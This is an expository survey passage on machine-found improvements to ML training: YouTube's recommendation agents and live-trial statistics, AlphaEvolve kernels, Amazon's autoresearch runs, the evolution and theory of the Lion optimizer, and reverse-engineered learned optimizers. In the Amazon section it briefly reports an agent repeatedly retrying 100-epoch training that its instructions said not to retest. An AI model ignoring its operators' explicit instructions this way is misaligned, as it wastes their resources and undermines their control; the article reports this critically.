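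Testing at extra sizes adds little compute, because the largest run uses most of the total. Adding runs at 1 and 10 units of compute to one at 100 raises the total by only 11%. Retuning both recipes takes more compute, but researchers can do most of it on the smaller models if they have a reliable rule for adjusting the settings with size. They can also vary model size and training data separately, which the Dublin experiments did not do.

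Researchers can make the largest run a stricter test by predicting its result from the smaller runs before they start it. Once all the results are in, they can always find a curve that fits. If the prediction is right, they have better reason to trust the same trend for a model somewhat larger than any they have trained.

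## Machine-found changes in live products

A team that tests a training recipe at several model sizes still relies on scores from its own data. A company with a large product can also test the new model on its users.

In a randomized live trial, or A/B test, software assigns some users at random to a model trained with the new recipe and others to the old model. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise behave alike on average. If their behaviour differs by more than chance would produce, the company can conclude that the new model caused the difference, even if it doesn't know why the recipe works.

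The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. With n users in each group and a standard deviation of s between users, the estimate's standard error is s√(2/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the interval includes zero, the data are consistent with no effect, but also with any gain or loss inside the interval.

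Detecting small effects takes very large trials. Suppose the standard deviation of watch time between users equals the average. Getting the standard error down to 0.015% of the average would then require about 90 million users in each group. Adjusting for users' earlier behaviour reduces that number, but most products still have too few users to detect gains of a few hundredths of a percent.

### YouTube's two agents

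*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that improve the model YouTube uses to rank videos on its watch page. Both agents run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The first agent runs every five minutes to propose edits, start training jobs and score the results offline. For a new optimizer or architecture, the score is the loss on validation data. Changing the reward, the formula that turns watch time and other signals into a training target, changes the meaning of the loss, so the agent uses another measure, such as how well the model's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time.

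Once a day, the second agent ranks the candidates, sends the best to live trials and ends trials of any that have dropped down the ranking. Its instructions also limit how far certain other metrics may move. Both agents read a shared journal of past results, so the first can avoid the kinds of changes that lowered the loss but failed with users. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the live results at the end.

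The table gives the published live effects with their 95% confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues do not name the two metrics.

| Change | YouTube-wide metric | Metric for that part of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer: Adagrad to RMSprop | +0.06% [+0.03, +0.09] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| Optimizer: training 4 times as fast | −0.01% [−0.05, +0.03], includes zero | +0.06% [−0.02, +0.13], includes zero |
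| Optimizer: training 2 times as fast again | +0.01% [−0.03, +0.05], includes zero | +0.09% [+0.04, +0.15] |
| Architecture: gated path | +0.06% [+0.02, +0.11] | +0.14% [+0.08, +0.21] |
| Architecture: refined gates | −0.02% [−0.05, +0.01], includes zero | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| Reward: new signal | +0.05% [+0.02, +0.08] | +0.17% [+0.13, +0.22] |
| Reward: tuned settings | +0.05% [+0.01, +0.08] | +0.21% [+0.13, +0.29] |

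These effects are tiny, but so are most improvements to a mature product. On the YouTube-wide metric, the agents' changes did better on average than 64% of the launches engineers made by hand over six months.

Adagrad, the old optimizer, divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. RMSprop uses a running average instead, as Adam does:

Adagrad: v ← v + g²,  w ← w − η · g / √v

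RMSprop: v ← ρv + (1 − ρ)g²,  w ← w − η · g / √v

The agent replaced Adagrad at a learning rate of 0.1 with RMSprop at 0.005 and ρ = 0.95. If gradients kept a constant size, Adagrad's updates would shrink to the size of RMSprop's after 400 steps and keep shrinking. RMSprop may therefore adapt better as videos and tastes change, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

The switch also changed the learning rate, the momentum and other settings. YouTube had rarely retuned its optimizers because of the cost, so a well-tuned Adagrad might have done just as well. That possibility hardly affects YouTube's decision, since the new configuration beat the one in use, but it matters more to another company deciding whether to adopt RMSprop. Even on a second part of YouTube, the agents chose a different optimizer, FTRL, which raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.03% [+0.01, +0.05].

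The two efficiency changes were attempts to save computing time, so an effect near zero was good enough. Wang and colleagues conclude that training became eight times as fast without sacrificing business metrics. But if the two effects are independent and add up, the combined interval for the YouTube-wide metric runs from about −0.06% to +0.06%, so the speedup could have lowered that metric by as much as RMSprop raised it.

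### Luck in a live trial

A change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of producing an interval entirely above zero, so 100 such changes would yield two or three apparent successes. Wang and colleagues list only successes and don't say how many live trials failed. The RMSprop gain is about four standard errors above zero, which would be unlikely even for the best of 100 changes with no effect.

The evidence for the tuned reward settings is more mixed. The agents tuned four numbers using only live results, so the same metrics guided the search and measured its outcome. The YouTube-wide gain is less than three standard errors above zero, and the best of 100 worthless changes would match that by luck more than one time in five. The gain on the narrower metric is about five standard errors above zero, which luck is much less likely to explain.

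The intervals also account for variation between users, but not for variation between training runs with different random seeds. If each group in a trial gets a single trained model, a lucky seed benefits everyone in the new group, and adding more users doesn't remove that effect.

### When a program can check the answer

Some machine-found changes need much less evidence because a program can compare their output with a known right answer. The clearest examples are kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a chip.

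Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which Gemini models write programs, automatic evaluators score them, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which ones to build on. The system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the multiplication 23% faster and cut training time by 1%, which implies that the multiplication had taken up roughly 5% of training time.

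Dividing the work differently doesn't change the product of two matrices. Engineers can run the old and new kernels on the same inputs and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. If the results match and the new kernel takes less time, the gain is real on that hardware, whether or not anyone can explain it.

Tests on random inputs can miss an unusual case. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, by up to 32.5%. Human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) checks machine-written kernels for correctness before they go into production, where they run 1.2 to 17 times as fast as standard PyTorch versions.

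An optimizer has no such right answer. A new optimizer is supposed to produce different weights from the old one, so engineers can't reject it for doing so. They have to measure whether the resulting model is better, and they can measure only some of what the model does.

Some changes that save training time also alter the resulting model. YouTube's agents sped up training by adjusting batch sizes, the number of passes over the data and optimizer settings, all of which affect what the model learns. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the launch, reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of a large model while improving its quality. Because the model's quality changed, comparing its outputs with the old version's could not have settled whether to use the new one.

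Activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions inside a network, also affect what it learns. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026), AlphaEvolve searched for new ones and found some very elaborate functions whose output depends on the whole batch of inputs. A model using one of these could give different answers to the same input depending on what else was in the batch.

AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for Google's job scheduler that decides which machine should take each job. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a bad ranking wastes capacity but doesn't send a job to a machine that can't handle it. But engineers still have to measure how much capacity the rule saves.

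The 1% saving remains the main published figure for Gemini's own training. The 2026 update describes regular use of AlphaEvolve in chip design but gives no new number for training time. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI systems that help build their successors with speeding up Gemini releases. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents now control part of the computing power used to develop the next models. Google hasn't disclosed how large that part is or how much of the recent progress came from the agents, so outsiders can't check Kavukcuoglu's claim.

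### Amazon's twelve weeks of autoresearch

Amazon researchers adapted Karpathy's autoresearch loop to book recommendations and published an unusually full account of what went wrong. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two systems. All its results are offline, although live pilots had begun.

The first system places books in a mathematical space so that books bought by the same people lie close together. Its score, Recall@6, measures how often the six nearest books include the customer's next purchase. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of work, while the agents reached 6.90%, which is 1.82 times as high.

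That figure comes from the best of 11 dates on which the researchers tested the final model. The average across all 11 dates was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the baseline, which is a gain about 23% smaller than the headline one. The average is the better estimate of what customers would see.

The agent also found that the hand-tuned system left out about 83% of the catalogue because those books had no purchase links to others. It wrote a fallback that placed those books using their text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold in one experiment. A program can count the added books exactly, but that count doesn't measure whether their recommendations are good.

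The second system sorts books into nested groups. The agent more than doubled the system's main score, which measures how similar the books in a group are. It also found that allowing more groups raised the score, although many of the deepest groups then held a single book. The researchers added limits and further measures, but none of the 15 runs met all three of their usability criteria. They eventually designed a fix outside the model.

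Other failures wasted computing time. Crashes and similar faults spoiled 18% of the first system's experiments. In one run of the second system, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluation timed out, until a person stepped in. The agent also tried training for 100 epochs (passes over the data) at least six times, though its instructions said that this caused overfitting and should not be retested.

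Two extra agents helped with the first system. One repaired code before it ran, and the other suggested a new direction when progress stalled. The best score rose from 1.10 times the baseline with the original agent to 1.45 with the repair agent and 1.82 with both. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that the extra agents' contributions are uncertain, because they added them one after another and the later scores also benefited from more experiments.

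Even a large offline gain may not benefit customers. Recall@6 measures how well a system predicts purchases that people made anyway, but a useful recommendation leads someone to a book they wouldn't otherwise have found. A live trial can measure the extra purchases that recommendations produce.

### What a live trial leaves out

A trial that lasts a few weeks can't measure effects that take months. Recommendations might raise viewing at first and gradually bore people, or slowly change what they look for. Companies can detect some of these effects by keeping a small group of users on the old system for a year after launch. Comparing that group with other users would also show the total effect of several launches. YouTube's seven estimates for the site-wide metric add up to 0.20%, but the changes may interact, and including only successful changes probably inflates the sum.

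Rare harms are hard to detect even in large trials. Suppose a change doubles the rate of a serious problem from 10 to 20 per million users. A trial with a million users in each group would fail to detect the increase about half the time, because the expected difference of 10 cases is less than two standard errors. Researchers also wouldn't detect the harm if they hadn't thought to count it.

The launch itself can also change conditions. During a trial, a new recommendation model may learn mostly from the behaviour of people using the old one. Once everyone has the new model, its recommendations shape the data it learns from. New products, new users or a different season could also change the effect, and it is hard to predict which of these matter without knowing why the improvement works.

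Published live trials are mostly successes. *RecEvolve* (2026) reports that an agent working on a large production system found candidates that improved results in live traffic, and *AutoLR* (2026) describes a similar system at the video company Kuaishou that runs its own guarded live trials. Companies often have records of the failures. *Auto-RecSys* (2026), for example, stores failed attempts as dead ends so its agents don't repeat them. If companies published the estimate and interval from every live trial, including the failures, outsiders could work out how far selection had inflated the reported gains.

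## Working out how discovered optimizers function

Live trials and benchmarks measure only what a new optimizer achieves. To learn how it works, researchers have to examine the optimizer itself, and the methods they can use depend on its form. Some searches produce a formula short enough to read. Others produce a neural network that turns gradients into weight updates, and its individual parameters mean little.

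### The search that produced Lion

Lion is the most thoroughly studied of the readable formulas. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a search at Google produced it. The search started from the code for AdamW, written as a short list of statements, and changed it at random. A mutation could insert a statement using one of 45 mathematical functions, delete a statement or change one of a statement's inputs. In each cycle, the search picked two programs at random from a population of 1,000, added a mutated copy of the better one and discarded the oldest program.

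Good programs are very rare in this space. The team also tried two million random programs, and the best was still much worse than AdamW. By the end of a search, about 70% of a program's statements had no effect on its output, and about 89% of new programs were equivalent to earlier ones. The software detected these duplicates without running them, so only 20,000 to 30,000 of the 200,000 to 300,000 programs in each search had to train a model. All the searches together took as much computing as a single TPU, Google's AI chip, can do in about 3,000 days.

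The search scored programs on small models, so it could overfit to them. Chen and colleagues watched for when a program's score on the small tasks kept rising but its score on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. One search reached that point after 15% of its run and another after 90%. Across 50 searches, those that reached it later tended to find programs that worked better on the larger task. The team then tested the most promising programs on a task ten times the original size, and tested only those that beat the baseline on a task 100 times the original.

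### From evolved code to a formula

The winning program needed cleaning up. After software had removed the statements with no effect, the core of the program still looked odd. For each weight it stored two numbers, m and v:

| Evolved code | Effect | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Clip g, then take its arcsine | Changes small gradients very little | Removed it, with no loss of quality |
| m ← 0.101g + 0.899v | Blends the new gradient with past ones | Rounded to 0.1 and 0.9 |
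| v ← −0.109g + 1.109m | Updates the record of past gradients | Replaced with 0.01g + 0.99v |
| update ← m / √(m²) | Gives +1 or −1 | Wrote it as sign(m) |
| m ← cosh(update) | None, since the next step overwrites m | Removed it |

Substituting the evolved formula for m into the one for v gives v ← 0.003g + 0.997v, which averages over about the last 330 steps. After rounding, the published version uses a factor of 0.99, which shortens the average to about 100 steps. The published Lion is therefore partly a human design, and the evidence for it comes more from the team's later tests than from the search.

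In the final version, m stands for the record of past gradients, and λ is the strength of weight decay:

c ← 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η · (sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Suppose a weight is 0.5, its stored average m is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.3, with η = 0.0001 and λ = 1. One step gives:

c = 0.018 − 0.030 = −0.012

w = 0.5 − 0.0001 × (−1 + 0.5) = 0.50005

m = 0.0198 − 0.003 = 0.0168

Lion uses only the sign of c to update the weight. The new gradient made c negative, so the weight rose, even though the stored average stayed positive. If Lion had used 0.99 in both places, c would have been 0.0168 and the weight would have fallen. Using two different constants lets Lion react quickly to the current gradient while still averaging over many past gradients.

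The team checked whether both constants were necessary by training an 87-million-weight vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic design as a language model. Lion reached 80.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.12% for AdamW. Using only the constant 0.9 lowered Lion's accuracy to 79.54%, and using only 0.99 lowered it to 79.90%, both below AdamW. AddSign, the formula that Bello and colleagues' search found in 2017, reached 78.50%.

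Lion's formula alone shows that it needs less memory than AdamW, because it stores one number per weight instead of two. Its effect on the loss is less consistent. When the team trained language models with up to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, Lion's loss was no different from Adafactor's, a memory-saving relative of Adam. According to Ranganath, most language-model training in 2026 still used AdamW as the reference optimizer.

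### Weight decay as a limit

In October 2023, eight months after Lion's publication, a group at the University of Texas at Austin worked out what problem Lion solves. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, prove that Lion minimizes the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. (The first author is a different Chen.)

The limit follows from the update formula. If a weight is larger than 1/λ, then λw is greater than 1. The sign term can only be +1 or −1, so the weight shrinks whatever the gradient. Even if the gradient pushes outward at every step, the excess shrinks by a constant factor:

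w_new − 1/λ = (1 − ηλ) · (w − 1/λ)

A weight that starts inside the limit can never cross it, provided that ηλ is less than 1.

It is harder to prove that Lion reduces the loss once the weights are inside the limit, because momentum can carry a weight past a low point, so the loss sometimes rises. The proof depends on finding another quantity that can only fall, called a Lyapunov function. For a ball rolling over bumpy ground, that quantity is total energy, which friction steadily reduces even as the ball's height goes up and down.

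The argument is easiest to follow for a single weight, with very small steps and without the extra emphasis on the current gradient. Let f be the loss and f′ its slope, and let m now average the negative gradients, so that it points downhill. Lion then becomes:

dw/dt = sign(m) − λw,  dm/dt = −f′(w) − m

The Lyapunov function is:

H = f(w) + |m| − λwm

Inside the limit, λwm can't exceed |m|, so H is never less than the loss. When H is differentiated, the terms containing f′ cancel, which leaves:

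dH/dt = −(1 + λ) · (|m| − λwm)

This is never positive, so H keeps falling until the weight settles, either where the slope is zero or where only the limit stops it from moving further downhill. Chen, Liu and colleagues prove the same result for many weights and with the emphasis on the current gradient restored. Their guarantee for steps of finite size is slightly weaker. They found H by working backwards from the inequalities they needed, with what they call "some guesswork".

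### How the group tested the theory

The theory predicts that weight decay raises the final loss only if the limit excludes the best weights. The group tested this on a simple function whose lowest point is at 1.5. The limit should exclude that point once the weight decay coefficient, λ, exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. In the test, the final loss began to rise when λ reached about 0.6.

The limit also appeared in real networks. In an image classifier with λ = 10, all the weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps. With λ = 20, they settled between −0.05 and 0.05, and with no weight decay they kept growing.

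The theory also predicted that replacing the sign with another function, which gives an optimizer that no search had produced, would change the shape of the limit. For example, if the optimizer divides c by its overall length, the limit should apply to the overall length of the weights instead of to each weight. The group tried this on two image classifiers and GPT-2, and the weights behaved as predicted. This is better evidence than a fit to Lion's behaviour, because it tests the theory on new cases.

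*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the theory from Lion to Muon, so a theory developed for a machine-found optimizer also explains part of how a human-designed one works. Muon's polar operation does for a matrix roughly what the sign does for a single number. With a weight decay coefficient of λ, Muon keeps every singular value of a weight matrix within 1/λ.

### When Lion beats Adam

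The limit doesn't explain why Lion would outperform AdamW. AdamW divides each average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so its updates are usually no larger than about 1 before they are multiplied by the learning rate. By the same argument, its weight decay should keep the weights within roughly similar limits.

In some runs the limit can't have mattered. The Google team trained the 7.5-billion-weight language model with a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, which puts the limit at 100. The sign term moves a weight by at most 0.0001 per step, so over the run's roughly 100,000 steps, a weight that started near zero could have moved no further than about 10. For the vision transformer, λ was 10, so the limit was 0.1, which a weight could reach within a few thousand steps. Lion lowered the vision transformer's error but not the language model's loss. That fits the idea that the limit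 helps, but the two runs differed in many other ways.

The theory also does not explain why Lion needs two constants. Removing the extra emphasis on the current gradient changes neither the limit nor the problem it solves, but the vision transformer then did worse than with AdamW. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that the emphasis resembles Nesterov momentum, which is known to speed up convergence on some problems, but they leave open whether it does so here.

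The theory also doesn't account for the effect of batch size. On the vision transformer, AdamW worked best with batches of 256 images and Lion with batches of 4,096. Lion may need larger batches because it uses only the sign of each update. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 0.1 and the noise in a small batch has a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring momentum, the measured gradient would have the right sign only 54% of the time. A batch 64 times as large would cut the noise to 0.125, and the sign would be right 79% of the time. The main theorems assume exact gradients, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

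The Google team suggested that the sign operation adds noise that makes it harder for a model to memorize its training data. In one comparison, a vision transformer trained with Lion had a higher training error than one trained with AdamW but was about two points more accurate on the validation images. A tight limit on the weights could produce the same pattern, so this result is consistent with both explanations.

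How well Lion works also depends on the type of network. When Chen, Liu and colleagues replaced Lion's sign function with other functions, the original did best on the vision transformer and GPT-2, but the order reversed on ResNet-50, an older kind of image classifier. They suspect that Lion suits transformers because the search that found it used transformers.

### What a formula can reveal without a theory

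Later searches have produced more formulas, usually without a theory to go with them. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, evolved this one in about 13 hours on one GPU, using three small image tasks:

w ← w − η · (0.73 · sign(g) + 3.63 · m / (√v + ε))

On CIFAR-10, the evolved optimizer scored 0.697 and Adam scored 0.647 on a measure based mainly on test accuracy. Marfinetz describes the evolved optimizer's learning rate of 0.0012 as slightly higher than Adam's usual 0.001. But the coefficients on its formula's two terms add up to 4.36, so when both terms are near their usual maximum of 1, it moves a weight by about 0.005, five times as far as Adam would. It also has its own learning-rate schedule. Some of its lead may therefore come from the larger steps and the schedule, and retuning Adam would show how much.

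The formula also omits Adam's correction for averages that start at zero. Marfinetz suggests that a gradual warmup makes up for this. Another possible explanation is that the evolved averaging constants, 0.855 and 0.936, made the correction unnecessary. With a steady gradient and Adam's usual constants, leaving out the correction would make the first step 3.2 times too large. With the evolved constants, the first step is only 0.57 times the corrected size, and later steps are at most about 15% too large.

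Anyone can do this arithmetic from the published formula. It doesn't prove either explanation, but it shows which experiments would be worth running.

### Neural networks as optimizers

A neural-network optimizer has no formula that a reader could check in this way. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, carried out an early and detailed study of what such networks do. For every weight of the model in training, their optimizer stores a list of numbers, its state h. A network F combines h with the latest gradient, and a weighted sum of the new state gives the update:

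h ← F(h, g),  w ← w + r · h

They trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks: linear regression, the Rosenbrock function (a standard test function with a curved valley), a small network that separates two crescents of points, and an 82,250-weight classifier of handwritten digits. Each optimizer learned to minimize the average loss over a training run. Each beat SGD with momentum, RMSprop and Adam on its own task, although the researchers had tried 2,500 settings for each of those three.

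One of the two main tools Maheswaranathan and colleagues used was a graph of the update against the gradient, with the state held constant. For plain gradient descent, the graph is a straight line, and the learning rate sets its slope. Familiar techniques change the line in recognizable ways. Momentum shifts it up or down, gradient clipping (a cap on the effect of large gradients) flattens its ends, and RMSprop changes its slope.

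The other tool comes from the study of dynamical systems. The researchers kept the gradient constant and looked for fixed points, states that F leaves unchanged. Close to a fixed point h*, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly:

h_new − h* ≈ J(h − h*) + b · g

Here J is a matrix and b a vector. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, J only multiplies the state by a number β. If v is the state's position along one of these directions, then:

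v ← βv + αg

This has the same form as momentum in SGD. With β = 0.9, for example, about 35% of a gradient's influence remains after ten steps.

**Momentum.** On the first three tasks, the optimizer's state always settled at a single fixed point, and one or two directions accounted for most of its behavior. For one of the linear-regression optimizers, the researchers extracted β and the learning rate from a single direction, and both matched the best values for ordinary momentum. Run without the rest of the network, that direction behaved almost exactly like the full optimizer, which is the most convincing result in the study.

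**Gradient clipping.** The graph flattened at large gradients, which limited how far they could move a weight. The amount of clipping depended on the task. In linear regression, most gradients fell on the straight part of the graph, but in the curved valley, more reached the flat ends. On the digits task, the graph bent back, so very large gradients produced smaller updates than moderate ones. The researchers saw this bend repeatedly with different random seeds but couldn't explain it.

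**Learning-rate schedules.** When the researchers fed the optimizer a gradient of zero, the state still drifted towards its fixed point. The drift ran along directions that the weighted sum ignores, so it didn't move the weights, but it changed the slope of the graph and therefore the effective learning rate. On linear regression and the digits, the learning rate rose and then fell, much as in schedules people write by hand.

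**Learning-rate adaptation.** Each constant gradient had its own fixed point, and on the first three tasks these formed an S-shaped curve. A run of large gradients moved the state towards one end of the S, where the graph was flatter and the learning rate lower. RMSprop has a similar effect, but the network produces it differently. The researchers suspect that this adaptation partly explains why the learned optimizers performed better. Ordinary momentum needs a learning rate low enough to remain stable when an occasional gradient is large, while the learned optimizers could raise theirs whenever gradients were small.

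The optimizer for the digits, by contrast, had a line of fixed points and used several kinds of momentum at once. It also gave later layers higher learning rates than earlier ones, though the researchers caution that it may have been responding to some other difference between the layers, not their order.

They didn't test the other mechanisms as directly as momentum, and they say they don't fully understand how the parts work together. The tasks were also tiny. The study shows that researchers can find familiar methods inside a network that nobody designed, but it doesn't show that the same tools would explain a network that trains large language models.

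### From networks back to formulas

Once researchers understand a learned network, they may be able to replace it with a formula. *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, from 2022, did this in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The researchers trained a network to supply one part of a learning algorithm, studied what it had learned, and used their findings to write a new algorithm with an explicit formula.

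Most reinforcement-learning algorithms train a system to predict something that people have chosen, often the total reward it can expect. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) instead used an automated search to choose what to predict, and the search found an alternative to expected reward. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, published in Nature in 2025, extends this approach. The system makes extra predictions that have no set meaning, and a second network, the meta-network, determines how it learns from them. Many copies of the system play different games, and the search adjusts the meta-network so that the copies learn to play better.

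In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report that an algorithm discovered on 57 Atari games also worked in games the search had never used. They found that some of the extra predictions had come to represent large rewards coming soon, and others how varied the system's future choices of action would be.

This helps explain what the algorithm tracks. But a network can carry information it doesn't use, so finding a signal for large rewards doesn't show that the signal speeds up learning. Removing that signal while leaving the others in place would be a more direct test. Other researchers can try this because Oh and colleagues have released the code and a trained meta-network.

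### Searching in a readable language

Researchers can also make sure that the result is readable by limiting what the search may write. In *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents write optimizers in a small programming language made for the purpose. One agent proposes an idea, a second turns it into programs, a third tests them and a fourth reviews the results. Before any training, a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that applies a matrix operation to a list. If the agents keep getting stuck, they can build a new operation from existing ones and add it to the language.

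The best program, RS-MR, changes Muon in a few lines. Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and cos measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 to 1:

M ← βM + (1 − β)G

s ← 0.9s + 0.1 · σ(cos(M, G) / τ)

U ← polar(rownorm(M)) / d,  d = 1 + 0.3 · σ(rms(M²) / 0.1)

a ← σ(cos(U, G) / 0.15)

W ← W − η · s · a · U

The function rownorm evens out the rows of the momentum matrix before the polar operation, and rms gives the typical size of the entries. RS-MR computes s and a separately for each block of the matrix. Both are larger when the gradients point consistently in one direction, so those blocks get larger updates. The table shows some of the results for a nanochat model with 1.1 billion weights:

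| Optimizer | Validation bits per byte |
|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.79838 |
| Fifth-best discovered program | 0.79844 |
| Muon | 0.80295 |
| AdamW | 0.89842 |
| Lion | 0.92010 |

Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs. If seed noise was similar to that in the nanoGPT speedrun, it would be around 0.0005 bits per byte. The lead over Muon would then be much too large to be luck, but the top five programs' scores would be too close to rank them reliably.

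The gap between Muon and AdamW is suspiciously large. At the lowest published estimate of how quickly loss falls with compute, AdamW would need more than nine times as much compute to match Muon. Even if loss fell twice as steeply, AdamW would need about three times as much. The careful benchmarks found a factor of 1.4 at most, so AdamW was probably poorly tuned here, and the same may be true of Lion.

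RS-MR's code is short and readable, but reading it doesn't establish why RS-MR beat Muon. The divisor d is always between 1.15 and 1.3, so dividing by it does little more than lower the learning rate. The factors s and a are both below 1, which shrinks the update further. A block whose gradients show no consistent direction gets only a quarter of its update. If Muon's learning rate was too high for this run, some of RS-MR's gain may have come from taking smaller steps. Li and colleagues didn't test the parts separately, and they say the reason for the improvement is still unknown.

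### What readability costs

No experiment has directly measured how much restricting agents to a readable language reduces performance. Measuring this would require running the same agents with the same compute, once in the restricted language and once with ordinary code.

The history of Lion shows that a search language can be too narrow. Bello and colleagues' search could combine averages of past gradients but couldn't change how it kept those averages, so it could never have found Lion's two constants. But more freedom doesn't always help. When the Google team added loops, conditions and new functions to Lion's search language, the results didn't improve. The team also argued that optimizers built from neural networks, which are even less constrained, often fail on models much larger than the ones they learned from. DiscoRL's success on unfamiliar games is a partial counterexample, although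 DiscoRL is a different kind of algorithm.

Readable formulas can also take more effort to find. A search can improve a neural network gradually by following gradients, but it has to change a formula by trial and error. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left this kind of formula search out of its experiments for that reason. Lion's search needed about 30,000 evaluations per attempt, and each evaluation takes more computation in reinforcement learning because it usually requires simulating an environment.

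The language's largest drawback may be what it leaves out. RS-MR updates only the weight matrices, while AdamW updates the other parameters and the rest of the recipe stays the same. The speedrun agents could change much more of the recipe, and did so in the May 2026 record.

A team can avoid these restrictions by searching freely and translating the result into a formula afterwards. It can then compare the two to see how much performance is lost in translation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' momentum-like optimizer performed almost as well when they reduced it to a single direction. But with more training, the optimizer began to outperform ordinary momentum, and a formula for momentum alone would not have reproduced that gain.

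## Testing an explanation for a gain

A theory can correctly describe how an optimizer behaves without explaining why it beats another one. For example, the theory of Lion predicted the limit on the weights, but AdamW's weights should have a similar limit. To explain a gain, researchers have to find a difference between the old recipe and the new one and show that it produces the gain.

Suppose a researcher says that a change speeds up training because it prevents occasional very large gradients. If that is right, the change should help most in runs where large gradients are common, and the researcher can test this on new runs. The researcher can also cap the gradients in the old recipe, which should give most of the gain without the change, and put large gradients back into the new recipe, which should remove the gain. The experiments also have to rule out other explanations. For instance,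 if the change also makes every update smaller, lowering the old recipe's learning rate might work just as well.

Until an explanation passes tests like these, it is only known to fit the existing results. Human researchers have often relied on such untested explanations too.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, quickly became a standard part of image classifiers. For each number x inside the network, it takes the mean and variance over the current batch and computes:

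x̂ = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε),  y = γx̂ + δ

Training adjusts γ and δ along with the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that every update to the early layers changes the inputs to the later ones, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. They called this change in inputs internal covariate shift, and said that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this explanation by reintroducing the shift in the layers' inputs. They trained an image classifier with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalization, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the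 unnormalized one. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

They also measured the shift more directly, by comparing a layer's gradient before and after an update to the earlier layers. Networks with batch normalization often showed at least as much shift as those without. In a deep network with no nonlinear functions, the version with batch normalization trained far better, even though its two gradients were nearly uncorrelated and the unnormalized version had almost no shift.

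The explanation had failed, but the method worked as well as before, so nobody had a reason to stop using it. The wrong explanation did mislead people looking for better methods, since it suggested that they should try to stabilize the inputs.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient stays accurate over a longer step and training can use higher learning rates. They proved a version of this under certain conditions and measured the effect in real networks. They also tried other normalizations, which produced more input shift than using no normalization. These still had a smoothing effect similar to batch normalization's and sped up training about as much.

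This is good evidence against the old account but weaker evidence for the new one, because no experiment removed the smoothness while keeping the rest of batch normalization. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers another explanation, that batch normalization helps by separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, so training can adjust each on its own. Weight normalization, a simpler method that also separates them, speeds up training in a similar way. The smoothness and separation accounts could both be partly right.

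### Why Adam beats SGD on language models

Adam is the standard optimizer for language models, but researchers still disagree about why it beats SGD with momentum. An early explanation was that text occasionally produces huge gradients, which disrupt SGD but have a limited effect on Adam. But in 2023 Kunstner and colleagues found that Adam kept its lead when every step used the whole dataset, which removes the noise from sampling batches. They later proposed that Adam leads because SGD learns rare words more slowly than common ones. Other researchers pointed to the attention layers, or to differences in curvature between the parts of a transformer.

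Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested several of these accounts on text, images, DNA and molecules, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers each time. They found a counterexample to each:

| Proposed cause | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Rare words | On DNA, with five tokens and nearly equal frequencies for the common ones, SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher |
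| Softmax attention | With convolutions in place of attention, SGD's loss on text was about 10% higher, compared with 8% before |
| Differences between a transformer's parts | On a vision transformer trained on a large image dataset, SGD's loss was about 12% lower |

The network's design unexpectedly affected which optimizer did better. On one image dataset, SGD's loss was 13% lower than Adam's with ResNet-50. Replacing batch normalization with a different normalization cut that lead to 7%, and also changing the activation function brought the two optimizers almost level. After a third change, to the convolutions, SGD's loss was 12% higher than Adam's.

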